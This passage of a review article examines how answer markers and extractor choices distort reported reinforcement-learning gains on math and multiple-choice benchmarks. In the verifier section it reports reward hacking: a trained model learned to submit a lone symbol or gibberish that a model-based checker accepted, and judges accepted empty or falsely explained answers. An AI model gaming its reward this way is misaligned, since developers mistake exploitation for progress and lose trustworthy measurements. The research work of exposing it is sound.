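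So most of the strict gain depended on rewarding the marker. The models trained without the requirement may still have learned something, because strict scoring would miss any better answers they wrote elsewhere. The individual Qwen runs ranged from a loss of 10.4 points to a gain of 21.9, perhaps because marker use can drift under a lenient reward.

Another experiment varied the answer marker. Some models had to put answers after hash signs and others in a box, in both the prompt and the reward. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the strict gain was 69.1 points with hash signs and 6.9 with boxes, even though both versions finished training with an accuracy of about 76%. The gains differed because the untrained model scored about 7% with hash signs and 69% with boxes, which it already knew well. Two more pairs of runs gave almost exactly the same ratio between the gains, and so did a different training algorithm,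 Reinforce++.

For SmolLM2, the choice of marker made little difference: the gain was 29.6 points with hash signs and 30.6 with boxes. In a related test, the untrained model usually omitted the requested marker, using hash signs in only 28.7% of responses when asked for them and boxes in only 17.2%. The strict gain is therefore large when the model rarely uses the required marker before training, whichever marker that is. A researcher could make the same training method look ten times as effective by choosing an unfamiliar marker.

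### What changes inside the model

Du and colleagues looked for the same distinction in the model's internal activity. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 600 steps, rewarding correct answers enclosed in answer tags or a box. The tag rate is their term for the share of responses with valid tags or a valid box.

They used a sparse autoencoder to interpret the model's activity. This small network learns to describe each pattern of activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature corresponds to a fixed direction in the activity, and researchers can often work out its meaning from the text that activates it most.

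When autoencoders are trained separately, the same feature can have a different number in each, which makes it hard to follow through training. Du and colleagues therefore trained a single autoencoder on activity from the untrained model and all later checkpoints. It had 12,288 features, of which 32 could be active at a time.

Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest in the last layers. The features that strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, the boundaries of mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new steps. Those that weakened responded to text such as connecting phrases or the objects and units in a problem. Du and colleagues interpret this as a change in layout more than in content. That interpretation is reasonable for paragraph breaks but less clearly right for arithmetic operators, since a model that writes more of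 them may also be doing more arithmetic.

They then tested whether these features could cause the change in scores. As the untrained model wrote, they added the directions of the strengthened features to its activity in a late layer, a technique called steering.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Untrained, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
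| Trained | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering reproduced the whole strict gain in this test, although the figure in the paper's abstract is around 80%. Random directions did not have the same effect. The lenient scores are too close to distinguish, because their 95% intervals overlap almost entirely. The table shows the best of four steering strengths, and the strongest reduced lenient accuracy to 0.8%. Even so, the result is good evidence that a fairly simple internal change can account for most of what the strict score measured in this model.

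Better arithmetic was harder to produce in this way. Du and colleagues removed another set of features, which seemed to support calculation, from the trained model. Its lenient accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35.8% to 24.2%, whereas removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. But adding the calculation features to the untrained model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points gained in training. They suggest that calculation depends on activity that the model has to sustain and adjust as it writes, which adding features at a constant strength can't reproduce. They found that training strengthened similar features in 3B and 7B models, but their causal tests at those sizes were inconclusive.

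Better answers don't necessarily require new abilities. Du and colleagues examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved 23.5% of them on average in a single attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Training had made successful solutions more likely, which helps a user who asks only once.

Strict scoring can make an improvement in format look like a new ability. Chang and colleagues sampled 256 responses to every GSM8K test question from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and counted the questions with at least one right answer. Under strict scoring, which requires the answer to follow the hash signs, the share rose from 95.3% before training to 98.6% afterwards. The model gained 49 questions and lost 5, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Under lenient scoring, the share went from 99.0% to 98.6%. The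 untrained model had already solved nearly all of the 49 gained questions, but had never put the right answer after the hash signs.

### Learning to stop

A lenient extractor that takes the last number can miss format gains when the untrained model continues past its answer.

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three base models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO, using five separate runs for each model. The prompt contained two worked examples, and the checker read the last answer that followed four hash signs. The untrained models tended to answer the question and then write more questions and answers until they reached the 256-token limit, so the checker could miss a correct first answer. Sullivan and Koller therefore also counted cases where the first of several answers was right.

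| Model | Last answer right, untrained | First or last answer right, untrained | Last answer right, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20% | 61% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% | 8% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1% | 3% | 12% |

Qwen's score rose by 59 points, and the model could have gained about 41 of them by stopping after its first answer. By the same calculation, stopping there accounts for about 6 points of Llama's 21-point gain and about 2 points of Gemma's 11-point gain.

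Sullivan and Koller report that Llama and Gemma nearly tripled their combined accuracy, the share of questions with the first or last answer right. Gemma's rounded figures suggest a fourfold increase, but 3% of the 128 test questions is only about four, so the ratio is very imprecise. The researchers also used the same questions to choose each run's best checkpoint, which probably inflates the trained scores a little.

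They conclude that Qwen mainly learned to use an ability it already had, while Llama and Gemma discovered new behavior. The ratios support this, but the differences in points do not. Beyond what stopping could explain, Qwen gained 18 points, Llama 15 and Gemma 9, so Qwen improved the most at solving the problems. Its gain looks mostly like format only because it also had so many correct first answers that stopping could recover.

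The study is mainly about language drift, a gradual change in a model's wording away from ordinary human language. A reward for the final answer alone does not directly constrain how the model words its working. Sullivan and Koller prove that such a reward allows unlimited drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning on example solutions limits it. Because the proof concerns what is possible, they also tested how much drift occurs in practice.

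The researchers cut off each model's reasoning at ten points and asked three small instruction-tuned models to guess the final answer from the visible part, without the question. The small models were worse at guessing from Llama's and Gemma's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even when the checkpoints compared had similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

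One problem asked for the price of grooming a dog, normally $100, after a 30% discount. The Llama model trained by reinforcement learning wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100" and then correctly answered $70. In another response, it wrote 2 − 25 = 23 and again gave the right answer. For both Llama and Gemma, models from different reinforcement-learning runs were also worse at following one another's working than models from different fine-tuning runs, so each reinforcement-learning run seems to have produced its own way of writing out solutions.

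One weakness of the comparison is that the fine-tuned models had learned from human-written GSM8K solutions, so we would expect their working to be clearer. Sullivan and Koller also did not run the test on the untrained models, so the models trained by reinforcement learning may already have written awkwardly before that training. The examples do show that neither a strict nor a lenient score detects confused wording when the final answer is right.

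### When format accounts for most of the gain

How much of a measured gain is format depends mostly on how often the untrained model already puts a readable answer in the required place. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct boxed its answers to 89.4% of MATH-500 problems, and its strict and lenient scores differed by only 0.2 points. Chang and colleagues trained it on similar problems, requiring boxed answers. The model had almost nothing left to learn about the format, so there was almost no format gain. In three runs, strict accuracy rose by 2.2, 1.4 and 0.0 points, and lenient accuracy by 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4.

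Lyu found the same in released models, most of which had 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K and MATH-500, 96% to 97% of the responses with a readable answer contained a box, both before and after reinforcement learning. The format gain was close to zero even with extractors that read only boxed answers.

Format matters most early in training. In the runs by Du and colleagues, about 86% of the feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. Lyu mentions a similar report from Xiaomi's developers that the first steps of reinforcement learning mainly adapted their model to the answer extractor. Once nearly every response has an answer the extractor can read in the right place, any further rise in strict accuracy has to come from better answers.

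Du and colleagues tested this by training for longer. Their 1.5B model had seemed to plateau only because the training schedule had shrunk the updates, so they continued for 2,000 steps with updates of constant size. Compared with the untrained model, lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408, strict accuracy from 0.050 to 0.408 and the tag rate from 0.108 to 0.983. Format still accounts for about 70% of the strict gain, but the lenient gain is 10.8 points, compared with 3.3 after the shorter training. These figures are consistent with a 120-question test on which the model would have gone from 36 right answers to 49 under lenient scoring, so chance may explain part of the improvement.

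Chang and colleagues also extended one of their Qwen2.5-1.5B runs from 100 steps to 300, and the lenient gain grew from 1.7 points to 5.2. However, their main comparison had found a lenient gain of 4.6 points after only 100 steps, so the growth could be mostly noise. Both experiments suggest that longer training improves answers, but neither shows by how much.

For its answers to improve, a model also needs problems that it can still learn to solve more reliably. Under lenient grading, Du and colleagues found gains of about 10 to 15 points in the base version of Qwen2.5-Math, but very little gain in the instruction-tuned version, which had already been trained extensively on mathematics.

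The effect of model size is less clear. In the GSM8K experiments by Chang and colleagues, the format gain was 60 points for the 1.5B model and 26 for the 1.7B model, but only 14 and 16 for the two 7B models. As a share of the strict gain, however, the format gain was no smaller in the larger models, and for Qwen2.5-7B it made up the entire strict gain. The larger models also followed the requested format much more often before training, so the experiments can't separate the effect of size from that of familiarity with the marker. The untrained model's extraction rate is probably a better predictor of the format gain than its number of parameters.

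## How the choice of extractor changes the reported gain

Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 80.3% on GSM8K in one public evaluation framework, 77.0% in another and 2.2% in a third. All three frameworks used pattern-matching rules to find the answers. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports these scores, along with 80.2% from its own extractor, a small language model trained to find answers.

A developer who saw the 2.2% would probably suspect the framework. An error is harder to notice when it affects only one of the two models in a comparison, because the result looks like an ordinary improvement. How much an extractor distorts a reported gain depends on which mistakes it makes and whether training makes them more or less common.

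### Right answers that checkers reject

A checker can miss a correct answer because the model wrote it outside the marker or ran out of tokens before reaching the marker. It can also find the answer but fail to match it to an equivalent reference answer.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often three popular rule-based checkers reject right answers. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics training sets and used GPT-4o to label whether each extracted answer matched the reference. Its labels closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers. The table gives each checker's recall, the share of right answers it accepted, on responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The last column covers a separate set of questions on subjects such as physics and finance.

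| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The Verl checker mostly compares strings, while the other two can parse mathematical notation. Even so, a rule-based checker rejected 45° when the reference was π/4. Each checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, was at least 98% on every dataset.

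Small choices in a checker's configuration can matter as much as the choice of checker. The survey *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers graded the same rewritten answers, all provably equal to the reference answers. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. In another audit, 38.5% of the 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected were correct.

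A checker that rejects some right answers tends to make a gain look smaller. Suppose a model's true accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, and the checker accepts 92% of right answers and no wrong ones throughout. The measured scores are 46.0% and 64.4%, so the measured gain is 18.4 points instead of 20. The checker's bias grows from 4 to 5.6 points even though its recall is constant, because the more accurate model gives more right answers for the checker to reject.

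Huang and colleagues also found lower recall for stronger models, apparently because those models solved problems with more complicated answers. If recall in the example falls from 96% to 92%, the measured gain shrinks further, to 16.4 points.

A change in format can inflate the reported gain. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared extraction methods with human readers on multiple-choice questions. Pattern-matching rules agreed with the readers at 97.9 out of 100 when the prompt prescribed an answer format, but at 84.3 when the models could reason freely. Reinforcement learning that requires an answer marker can work like a permanent format instruction. If the rules extract answers accurately from the trained model but not from the base model, the reported gain will be too large.

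### Wrong answers that checkers accept

Rule-based checkers give false credit less often, but they can still pick up a stray last number or make stranger mistakes. According to *Checking the Checkers*, one checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, probably because it allows a small relative error.

A language model can recognise equivalent answers that no one wrote a rule for, but it makes more mistakes. In one test on MATH-500 that the survey cites, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Molfese and colleagues found a similar weakness in model-based extractors, which sometimes assign an answer to a response that contains no valid one.

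Huang and colleagues got better results by combining the two kinds of checker. In their hybrid, a 1.5B reasoning model reviewed only the answers that Math-Verify had rejected. This raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision around 98%. When they trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with each checker as the source of reward, its best average on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3% with the hybrid and 55.0% with Math-Verify alone.

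Then they fine-tuned the 1.5B reviewer to judge answers more accurately, and it did better on their fixed test set. But after about 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the 7B model had learned to submit a single character such as "{", or a long stretch of gibberish, which the reviewer accepted as correct. The training reward jumped, while the scores GPT-4o gave the same responses fell steeply.

They then tested many model-based checkers with deliberately bad answers to 471 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 29.7% of answers made of empty symbols and 61.6% of those with one kind of false explanation. The 3B version of xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted about 1% at most in the main categories. When the researchers used it in training, the rewards it gave stayed close to GPT-4o's.

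Even a large judge can accept bad answers, and its error rate depends heavily on the attack. Qwen2.5-72B accepted at most 1.3% of the bad answers in those categories, but *Checking the Checkers* cites another study in which the same model accepted 66.8% of responses that contained only a symbol or a generic opening such as "Thought Process:". Published error rates for a judge are therefore a poor guide to its error rate on a model trained to maximize its scores.

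Training can inflate the measured gain by teaching a model a judge's weaknesses, which an untrained model has had no chance to learn. *CompassVerifier* (2025) introduces a family of trained checkers for both evaluation and reward, on the grounds that string matching often fails on unpredictable output. A developer who uses one checker for both purposes could easily mistake exploitation for progress. Huang and colleagues became suspicious because the training reward had jumped, yet the model's best benchmark average was barely higher than with Math-Verify alone (55.6% against 55.0%), so they used GPT-4o to check the rewards.

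### Multiple-choice gains in released models

Developers often take models trained on mathematics, test them on multiple-choice questions from other subjects, and treat an improvement as evidence that the training improved the models' general reasoning. Lyu examined how much of this improvement comes from the extractor.

He started with pairs of released models, each a base model and a model that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning alone. Four pairs had gains he could analyse. They come from the SimpleRL releases and use three 7B base models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B (in two pairs), Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Every model answered the same 500 questions from each of MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. One prompt asked for the answer as a letter in a box, and the other, which Lyu calls the plain prompt, made no format request of its own.

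He then scored the stored outputs with the four public extractors described earlier and with a fixed extractor of his own. The fixed extractor accepts a letter in a box, alone on a line, or after "the answer is", "Answer:", "option" or "choice". It doesn't guess from other letters in the text.

A comparison consists of one pair of models, one benchmark, one prompt and one public extractor. In 100 comparisons the fixed extractor could read both models' outputs well enough, and in 46 of these the gain under the public extractor was clearly positive. Across the 46, the average gain was 22.5 points under the public extractor and 4.0 points under the fixed extractor on the same outputs. The difference of 18.5 points is the format gain, which makes up 82% of the reported gain (95% interval 77% to 87%).

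Leaving out comparisons with small or negative gains could have exaggerated this figure. Lyu found a format share of 79% across all 100 readable comparisons, and 75% without the four whose reported gain was exactly zero. When language models replaced the fixed extractor for reading a sample of the responses, the share was 77%, with an interval from 70% to 85%.

The format gain comes from trained models boxing their answers more often. Among responses with a readable answer, 26.6% of the base models' contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. Most of the base models' unboxed answers followed a phrase such as "the answer is". Responses cut off at the token limit don't explain the difference, because the gap was wider on questions where neither model reached the limit (34.7% against 81.9%).

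The overall format share of 82% also depends on which extractors were used. The two that read only boxes accounted for 89% of the total reported gain, and their format shares were 85% and 83%. The extractor from the developers of Qwen2.5-Math, which can also find letters in the text, had a format share of 56%. A study that used only this extractor would have reported smaller gains, with a smaller share due to format.

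### One set of outputs, four different gains

The ARC-Challenge results for Qwen2.5-7B show how far extractors can disagree. These are the gains that Lyu obtained from a single set of outputs, with the prompt that asked for a box:

| Where the extractor looks | Gain from training |
|---|---|
| The last box only (two extractors) | +30.6 points |
| Any clearly stated answer (Lyu's fixed extractor) | +9.8 points |
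| A box, then letters in the text (Qwen2.5-Math) | +1.0 point |
| A line of the form "Answer: B" (OpenAI) | −1.8 points |

With the fixed extractor, 20.8 of the 30.6 points (68%) count as format gain. The loss in the last row is also due to format, because neither prompt asked for an "Answer:" line and the trained model usually put its answer in a box.

Most of the remaining 9.8 points probably come from missed answers in the base model's outputs rather than a real improvement. Of the 500 outputs from each model, the fixed extractor could not read an answer in 56 from the base model and 7 from the trained one. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the right letter in 43 of those 56. In most of those 43, the base model had written out the whole option on its own line, and in many it had written "boxed{B}" without the backslash needed for a valid command.

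Crediting those 43 answers raises the base model's accuracy by 8.6 points, from 78.4% to 87.0%, compared with 88.2% for the trained model under the fixed extractor. The language-model readers also found no gain, judging each model right on 90% of a sample of 80 questions. Format may therefore account for nearly all of the 30.6-point gain on these outputs.

The fixed extractor found 444 answers from the base model, of which 88.3% were right, and 493 from the trained model, of which 89.5% were right. Almost all of the measured gain came from finding more answers. Even though a fixed extractor applies the same rules to both models, the gain it measures can still include some uncounted format gain.

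Disagreements this large are common in Lyu's data. He compared extractors across 112 combinations of pair, benchmark and prompt, including some in mathematics. The median difference between the largest and smallest reported gain was 15 points. Without the two OpenAI extractors, which search for a line that the prompts did not specify, the median was still 10 points.

### Where the 82% stops holding

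The format share was 79% when the prompt asked for a box and 86% with the plain prompt, as one would expect if the base model uses more boxes when asked to. A third prompt, used in the pilot with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU described earlier, gave a share of only 31%, because most of the remaining gain came from the model stating a readable answer more often.

The result also did not hold for the one larger pair with enough gains to analyse, Qwen2.5-32B and a model trained from it with DAPO, a different reinforcement-learning recipe. The pair's format share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Before generating these outputs, Lyu had written that a share below 40% would limit his main result to models of 7B and below.

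When the prompt asked for a box, the 32B base model used one in 99.2% of its outputs, so a box-only extractor could read nearly all of its answers. The reported gain of 6.4 points was close to the 5.8 points measured with the fixed extractor. We would expect this if how often a base model already uses the marker determines how much it can gain from better formatting.

The agreement between extractors is less reassuring with the plain prompt. One box-only extractor could extract answers from only 0% to 3% of the base model's outputs and 12% to 19% of the trained model's. The gains measured with it were 9.8 to 12.2 points, nearly all from the trained model's few boxed answers. The fixed extractor worked on most of both models' outputs, and the gains measured with it were 10.4 to 12.8 points. These gains are similar in size but come from different answers, so a format share near zero can be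 a coincidence. Seven of the nine comparisons for this pair used the plain prompt.

In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed extractor erred in the other direction. On 100 questions, it showed a 19-point drop in accuracy after training, mainly because the trained model had moved its answers to places the extractor didn't check. Among the answers it found, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.5%. A box-only extractor showed no change because it couldn't extract answers from the model's outputs before or after training, and another extractor measured a gain of 5 points.

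That 5-point gain was a scoring artifact. When the extractor found no box, it returned the whole response, and Lyu's program graded the first character of the extractor's output. A response that began with "Answer" therefore counted as choosing option A. The extractor's developers apply it only to a box inside answer tags, so the mistake was using it elsewhere.

None of these figures measures how much of a published gain comes from format. The SimpleRL-Zoo paper reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU, a gain of 18.6 points. On Lyu's outputs for the same two models, with the prompt that asks for a box, the score rose 3.8 points with the fixed extractor and 31.8 with a box-only one, but fell 12.2 with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor. His questions, prompts and sampling settings differed from the paper's, so none of his figures can be subtracted from the 18.6.

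Published results could still contain a format gain. Lyu looked at 18 releases of reasoning models, which reported 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside mathematics. The developers extracted answers from generated text for 13 of these sets and did not explain the method for 3. For the remaining set, they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. That method has no extractor, so it can't produce a format gain, but it also gives the model no chance to reason before answering.

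### Base models that score too low

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay about low baselines in seven reinforcement-learning papers. They compared the papers' results with figures from the models' developers or from standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the comparison figure for the untrained one. Besides answer format and parsing, they suggest causes of the low baselines such as the sampling temperature, the token limit and the lack of worked examples in the prompt.

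*Spurious Rewards* gives the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B a score of 49.4% on MATH-500, while a standardised evaluation gave it 64.3%. The model trained to produce boxes reached 63.2%. If the higher baseline is right and the trained models' scores stay the same, the gain from training to produce boxes disappears, and the gain from training on true answers falls from 29.1 points to 14.2.

One reader objected that a better evaluation setup might also change the trained model's score. It could add 15 points to every model, which would leave the gains intact, or only to the untrained model, which would reduce them. Testing both models in the same setup would show which is true.

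The authors agreed that this would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. They asked researchers to publish the individual outputs behind their scores so that others could check them. They also narrowed their main point, saying that if better settings alone can raise accuracy, it is unclear whether reinforcement learning has improved reasoning. The reader concluded that the papers had given too little evidence for their claims, a weaker criticism than calling the claims false.

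The objection is a good one, since a bias that is the same for both models cancels out of the gain.

### Testing both models in the same setup

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, made this kind of comparison for models whose weights were public. The 64.3% that the essay cites comes from their work. They tested untrained and trained models with the same software and an extractor that can parse mathematical notation, and they chose sampling settings to suit each model. On MATH-500, which they ran three times per model, the averages were:

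| Starting model | Before | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3% | 76.5% to 79.4% (three models) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% | 77.9% and 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84.9% | 84.1% to 87.9% (nine models) |

The three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept gains of 12 to 15 points, so training this base model still produces a substantial gain under fairer testing. The distilled DeepSeek model, which had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, improved much less. The essay covers different models, so these results don't settle the dispute about those papers.

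The same setup may not suit both models. The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% on MATH-500 in this evaluation, and its instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%. In Sullivan and Koller's tests, with two worked examples in the prompt, the same base model's first or last answer was correct on 61% of GSM8K questions. MATH-500 is harder than GSM8K, but the low score probably also reflects difficulty with the prompt or with ending its response. A model trained from this base could gain many points just by overcoming that difficulty.

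Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that changing the sampling temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and that running the same model on different hardware moved it by up to 8 points on the 2024 AIME. On that test, a 7B model scored 22.2% in one evaluation framework and 17.7% in another. The frameworks differ in prompts and software as well as extraction, and the 4.5-point gap is little more than one of the test's 30 questions. The researchers recommend at least ten runs for tests this small.

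A second extractor can only reveal errors in how a program reads the finished text, so it can't correct for any of these settings, which change what the model writes.

### What to report about an extractor

The same outputs can produce a gain of 30.6 points with one extractor and 1.0 point with another, so a reported gain is hard to interpret unless the researchers name the extractor. Even the name may not be enough, because results can depend on which parts of the code were run. The Qwen2.5-Math evaluation code first calls an extraction function, then searches the text for a letter if the function hasn't returned one. When Lyu left out this second step, the ARC-Challenge gain rose from 1.0 to 12.8 points. Researchers should publish the exact version of the code and say which parts they ran.

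Developers should also report the base model's extraction rate, which they can measure before training. For Qwen2.5-7B on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, OpenAI's extractor found a letter in 5.7% of outputs, a box-only extractor in 29.0%, and the Qwen2.5-Math extractor in 88.1%. With the first two, a model could gain a lot just by putting its answers where the extractor can find them. In Lyu's main comparisons, the format gain was generally smaller with extractors that found more of the base model's answers, although this pattern comes mostly from one extractor.

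The extraction rate should be reported for both the base model and the trained model. A large difference between the two rates warns that some of the gain may come from formatting. In the ARC-Challenge case, the fixed extractor found an answer in 88.8% of the base model's outputs and 98.6% of the trained model's. Similar rates are reassuring only if both are high, because when both are low, the gain depends on a small and possibly unusual part of the outputs.

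Finally, researchers can score the stored outputs again with a second extractor that looks for answers in other places. Rescoring takes little compute. Generating the outputs for Lyu's seven pairs took about 30 hours of GPU time, but a laptop could do all the scoring. If the two extractors give different gains, the most informative responses to read are those where only one extractor found an answer.

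Hochlehnert and colleagues call for researchers to release their outputs, and Chandak and colleagues call for them to release the trained models as well. Anyone with the outputs can test a different extractor, but testing a different prompt or token limit requires the models. If a paper releases neither, readers cannot tell whether the answers improved or only became easier for one extractor to parse.

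## Why format adherence can fall while accuracy rises

A lenient extractor can recover an answer from the wrong place, but the user still hasn't received the format they asked for. Reinforcement learning can make such lapses more common even as the model's score rises. The model's formatting can drift if the reward ignores format. A reward that always requires the same format can train the model to use it even when a user asks for a different one. A model can also write such long responses that it reaches the token limit before marking an answer.

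### Training with one marker and asking for another

Chang and colleagues tested whether learning one format displaces another. They trained five pairs of models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K problems. The prompt and the reward both required one model in each pair to box its answers and the other to write them after four hash signs. They then gave every model the 1,319 test questions and asked for answers in each format.

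The untrained model already used a box in 99.8% of responses when asked for one, and hash signs in 95.45% when asked for those. The table shows how the box-trained models responded to requests for hash signs. Some responses contained both markers.

| Model | Responses with the hash marker | Change in points | Responses with a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.45% | | 7.1% |
| Box-trained, run 1 | 60.1% | −35.3 | 94.1% |
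| Box-trained, run 2 | 25.6% | −69.8 | 92.3% |
| Box-trained, run 3 | 98.0% | +2.5 | 5.6% |
| Box-trained, run 4 | 59.5% | −35.9 | 71.9% |
| Box-trained, run 5 | 21.1% | −74.4 | 96.1% |

In four of the five runs, the model kept using boxes after the request changed. Of the 3,082 responses without the hash marker in those runs, 3,071 contained a box.

In the first run, the model's score on boxed answers rose from 88.3% to 92.3% when measured by the program that had supplied the training reward. A more tolerant box extractor measured a gain of only 0.6 points, so most of the improvement was in format. Strict accuracy with hash signs fell from 77.7% to 56.4%, a drop that a developer who tested only the trained format would have missed.

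To check whether the answers had changed too, Chang and colleagues took the hash-trained model's lead over the box-trained model when asked for hash signs and subtracted its lead when asked for a box. Averaged over the five pairs, this crossed difference was 47.1 points for use of the requested marker and 42.7 points for strict accuracy. With Math-Verify, which searches the whole response, it was −0.2 points, and it never exceeded 1.2 points in either direction. The box-trained models were apparently still producing correct answers but writing them in the wrong format.

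The crossed difference doesn't measure an advantage that a model has under both requests. In the third pair, for example, the hash-trained model scored 1.2 points higher than the box-trained one when asked for hash signs and 1.7 points higher when asked for boxes, according to Math-Verify. The small crossed differences therefore don't show that the paired models were equally good at mathematics.

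Every prompt for the box-trained models asked for a box, so a model that always used a box earned the same reward as one that still followed the request.

However, the displacement went in only one direction. Models trained on the hash format still used a box in at least 99.5% of responses when asked for one. Qwen2.5 models had already learned the box format well in earlier training, which may explain why they kept using it.

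To check whether the result depended on the exact wording of the request, the researchers also wrote two paraphrases and tested every model on 300 of the questions. Use of the hash marker fell by an average of 41.5 points with the original wording, and by 34.3 and 41.1 points with the paraphrases. With all three wordings, it fell in the same four box-trained models and rose in the third run's model. The paraphrases were close to the original, so we can't tell whether a much more forceful request would have worked.

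### Changing only the marker

A supervised experiment gives more direct evidence that a model can learn a preference for a marker. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 7,377 worked GSM8K solutions. Each solution had two versions, identical except that one ended with hash signs and the other with a box. The training prompts contained only the question, with no request for a format.

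Before this training, the model's strict accuracy was 55.9 points higher when the researchers asked for a box than when they asked for hash signs. After training on solutions with boxes, the difference was almost the same, at 55.4 points. After training on solutions with hash signs, it reversed, and accuracy was 53.5 points higher with hash signs. These are averages over three seeds, which gave nearly identical results. In the first seed, strict accuracy was:

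| Marker in the training solutions | Asked for hash signs | Asked for a box |
|---|---|---|
| Hash signs | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Box | 0.1% | 55.6% |

Both fine-tuned versions almost completely ignored the format request. Their lenient accuracy also fell from 70% to about 55%, so a model can acquire a strong format preference while its answers get worse. The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning works the same way. The displacement was also much more complete than in the 7B models, probably in part because the fine-tuned models never saw a format request during training.

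Reinforcement learning can also converge on a format for reasons other than accuracy. *Echo Chamber* (2025) studied models of 150 million to 1 billion parameters whose pre-training data contained solutions in several formats. Training usually made one format dominant. In one 1-billion-parameter model, the dominant format was ordinary prose, even though another format had been more accurate at the start of training.

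### When displacement does not happen

The third run suggests that displacement is not inevitable, since it used the same recipe as the other four. Chang and colleagues found a clearer exception in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. They trained pairs of models, one to answer in JSON and the other in XML, and asked each model for both formats. The crossed difference in use of the requested format was only 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 points in three seeds. Training on either format slightly improved the model's use of the other.

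The researchers chose JSON and XML because the untrained model already used each on request in over 97% of responses. They suggest that familiar formats are less likely to interfere with each other. But Qwen had used hash signs in over 95% of responses before training, so a high starting rate does not by itself protect a format. The experiments also differ in model family and kind of format, and any of these differences could explain the result.

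A test with SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct supports the idea that displacement comes from rewarding the marker. The crossed difference in marker use was 64.1 points when the reward required the marker and −6.5 points when a right answer earned the reward with or without it. The test used a single seed, and the untrained model rarely followed either request, so it doesn't show that a lenient reward preserves good formatting.

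### The right marker with the wrong value

A high format rate doesn't guarantee that the model puts its answer in the requested place. Chang and colleagues gave the 500 problems in MATH-500 to the hash-trained Qwen2.5-7B from the first pair, again asking for hash signs. The model used the marker in 99.4% of responses, up from 63.4% before training. But in 67 responses, it put the right answer in a box and a wrong value after the hash signs. The untrained model did this 3 times and the box-trained model twice.

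The cause is probably the model's habit of writing only digits after the hash signs. When asked to put its answer in a box instead, the same model had a strict accuracy of 76.6%, slightly above the untrained model's 75.0%. It could still solve the problems, but it no longer reported some of its answers correctly after the hash signs. A monitor that only checked for the hash signs would have recorded a large improvement.

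The box-trained model had the opposite problem. It used hash signs in only 48.6% of responses, and its strict accuracy with them fell by 10.4 points, although its accuracy under Math-Verify showed no clear change. Under strict scoring, it got 89 problems wrong that the untrained model had got right, but in 72 of these it had given the right answer in a box.

### Running out of tokens

Truncation can account for almost all of a model's missing answers. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), raising the response limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced the share of responses that were truncated from 9.6% to 3.2%, and the share that had no extractable answer from 9.8% to 3.3%.

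Training can make truncation much worse if the reward favors length. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and long responses. The reward did not depend on the answer. Average length rose from 136 tokens near the start to about 250 in the second half of training, just below the 256-token limit. Because the prompt asked for the answer on the last line, the limit often cut it off, and the format rate fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

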